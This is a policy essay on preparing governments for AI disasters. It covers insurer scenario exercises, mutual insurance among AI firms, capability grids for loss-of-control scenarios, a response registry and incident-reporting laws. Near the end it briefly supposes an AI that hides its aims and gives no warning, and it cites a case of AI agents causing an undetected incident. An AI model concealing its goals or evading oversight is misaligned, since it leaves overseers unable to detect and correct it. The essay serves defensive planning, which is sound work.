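Exercises rarely produce an estimate of what a disaster would cost. Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, has proposed using insurers to produce one. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) recommends copying a yearly exercise that the US Treasury runs under its terrorism insurance programme.

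The Treasury writes a detailed scenario for an attack that has never happened. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates and the time the cloud service takes to recover. Insurers then estimate their losses and how much they, other insurers and the government would each pay. Nearly all insurers have to take part, and at least 90% respond. The programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. In another scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the estimated losses were more than $240 billion.

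*Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and colleagues, gives the theory behind the proposal. It divides disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. A planner who looks only at history leaves out the last two groups. Suppose past kinds of accident cost an average of $1 billion a year, and an imagined disaster has a 0.5% annual chance of costing $600 billion. The imagined disaster adds $3 billion a year to the expected loss, so a planner using only the historical record would count just a quarter of the total. Writing scenarios moves disasters from the unimagined group to the imagined one, where somebody can estimate them.

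They want one group to write the scenarios and another to estimate the losses, so that a vivid story doesn't inflate the estimate. They expect this approach to calm exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers. That is plausible, but nobody has tried the approach for AI.

The Treasury's exercise estimates the loss *if* the attack happens. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues also want insurers to estimate the probability, which is much harder. Insurers are meanwhile pulling back from AI, as Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Carpenter and colleagues reply that people also considered terrorism uninsurable in late 2001. That is true, but the terrorism insurance market still depends on the government to cover most of the largest losses.

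*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests that the leading AI companies insure one another. With their own money at stake, they would have a reason to enforce standards and examine each other's accidents. They know more about their models than any outside insurer does, but they could also agree to go easy on one another.

Neither approach can price extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Both are more useful for disasters that a country would survive, and estimates for those disasters would at least replace some of the invented numbers in a payoff table.

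### Check what the government can do

Mengesha and colleagues turn scenarios into a list of things a government must be able to do, such as contain a deployed model. Their full grid pairs 65 of these capabilities with 28 scenarios, which cover loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each pair, they ask whether the capability would help, whether a government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then rate its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

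In their pilot, the most widely useful capabilities were mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. Both ranked near the top under most decision rules, so a government could start on them before deciding how cautious to be. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright, which favoured containing deployed models. Only one of the 13 capabilities rated looked easy to improvise. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them.

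If that last result is right, partial preparation may achieve very little. If each of 12 essential capabilities has an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that all 12 work is 0.95¹², or about 54%. A minister who hears that the country is "95% ready" should ask whether that figure applies to a single capability or to all 12 together.

The pilot is far too small to justify spending decisions. The research team did the rating itself, covered only a fifth of the capabilities and rated each at most twice. Mengesha and colleagues say the ranking is tentative. They also point out a hidden value judgement in their method. It gives every scenario equal weight, so the choice of how many scenarios of each type to include determines how much each danger counts. The method doesn't specify triggers, so it has to be combined with a plan that does.

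*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* addresses a different weakness: companies and governments don't know how the others would respond. Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and contain little about working together if prevention fails. For instance, a company might plan to move its work to a cloud provider during a crisis, while the provider plans to shut down.

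Mengesha proposes a public registry of planned responses to scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do, at what threshold and with what resources. The filings would be checked for gaps and conflicts, and companies could lose a deposit if they failed to act as promised.

The argument relies on comparisons with nuclear safety, pandemics and critical infrastructure rather than on tests of the registry itself. Mengesha also cites experiments in which people stopped contributing to prevent a shared disaster when they didn't know where the threshold was. Organisations could, Mengesha admits, file impressive plans they don't intend to follow, and surprise drills would help to catch these. Mengesha also admits that the regulated companies could influence the choice of scenarios and that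 a full registry could create false confidence.

### What governments do now

The UK's National Risk Register ranks dangers by likelihood and impact. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment behind it leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a one in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. The register also treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running pressure rather than a sudden emergency.

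The likelihood limit alone wouldn't exclude extreme AI scenarios. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 averages about one in 20,000 a year, five times the limit. The two-year horizon is a bigger obstacle, because a danger expected in the 2030s may need preparations that take five years. The UK separately reviews its ability to respond to emergencies. The 2026 review covered 23 capabilities, and for the first time a separate team tried to find weaknesses in the results. Mengesha and colleagues see this review as the natural place to plan for sudden AI crises, but no government body is yet responsible for working out which AI capabilities the country needs.

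American states have concentrated on reporting. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the deadlines as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California requires notice within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

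These reports could become useful signposts, but a reporting deadline starts only when the company learns of the incident. In *Robot Insurgency*, nobody knew for a week that AI agents were responsible. The high thresholds for harm also leave out many of the smaller failures that would make the best early warnings. A report helps only if the office that receives it has the staff and legal powers to act, and the duty to report provides neither.

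### A thin record with events that can't be repeated

The most serious objection to all these methods is that they have little track record with events that can happen only once. A water agency can correct its plan after a drought, which would be impossible after extinction. Even the successful examples mostly show that officials adopted the advice, not that it led to better results than ordinary planning. If a country prepares and no catastrophe follows, it won't know whether the preparations worked or the danger was never there.

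Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that when experts and leaders are sure to be surprised, relying on predictions can undermine trust and lead to bad decisions. This is a good reason to distrust a plan that depends on one forecast. But a plan designed to be robust across many futures could still fail, because the disaster could come from one that nobody included.

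Adaptive plans also depend on getting a signal while there is still time to act. A secretive attacker or an AI that hides its aims may give none, so a government also needs to build defences in advance, and should assume that some of its triggers will never fire.

Leaders can use smaller events to test parts of the plan. A cyberattack on one hospital will show whether the emergency contacts answer, whether the backups work and whether anyone has the authority to disconnect a network.
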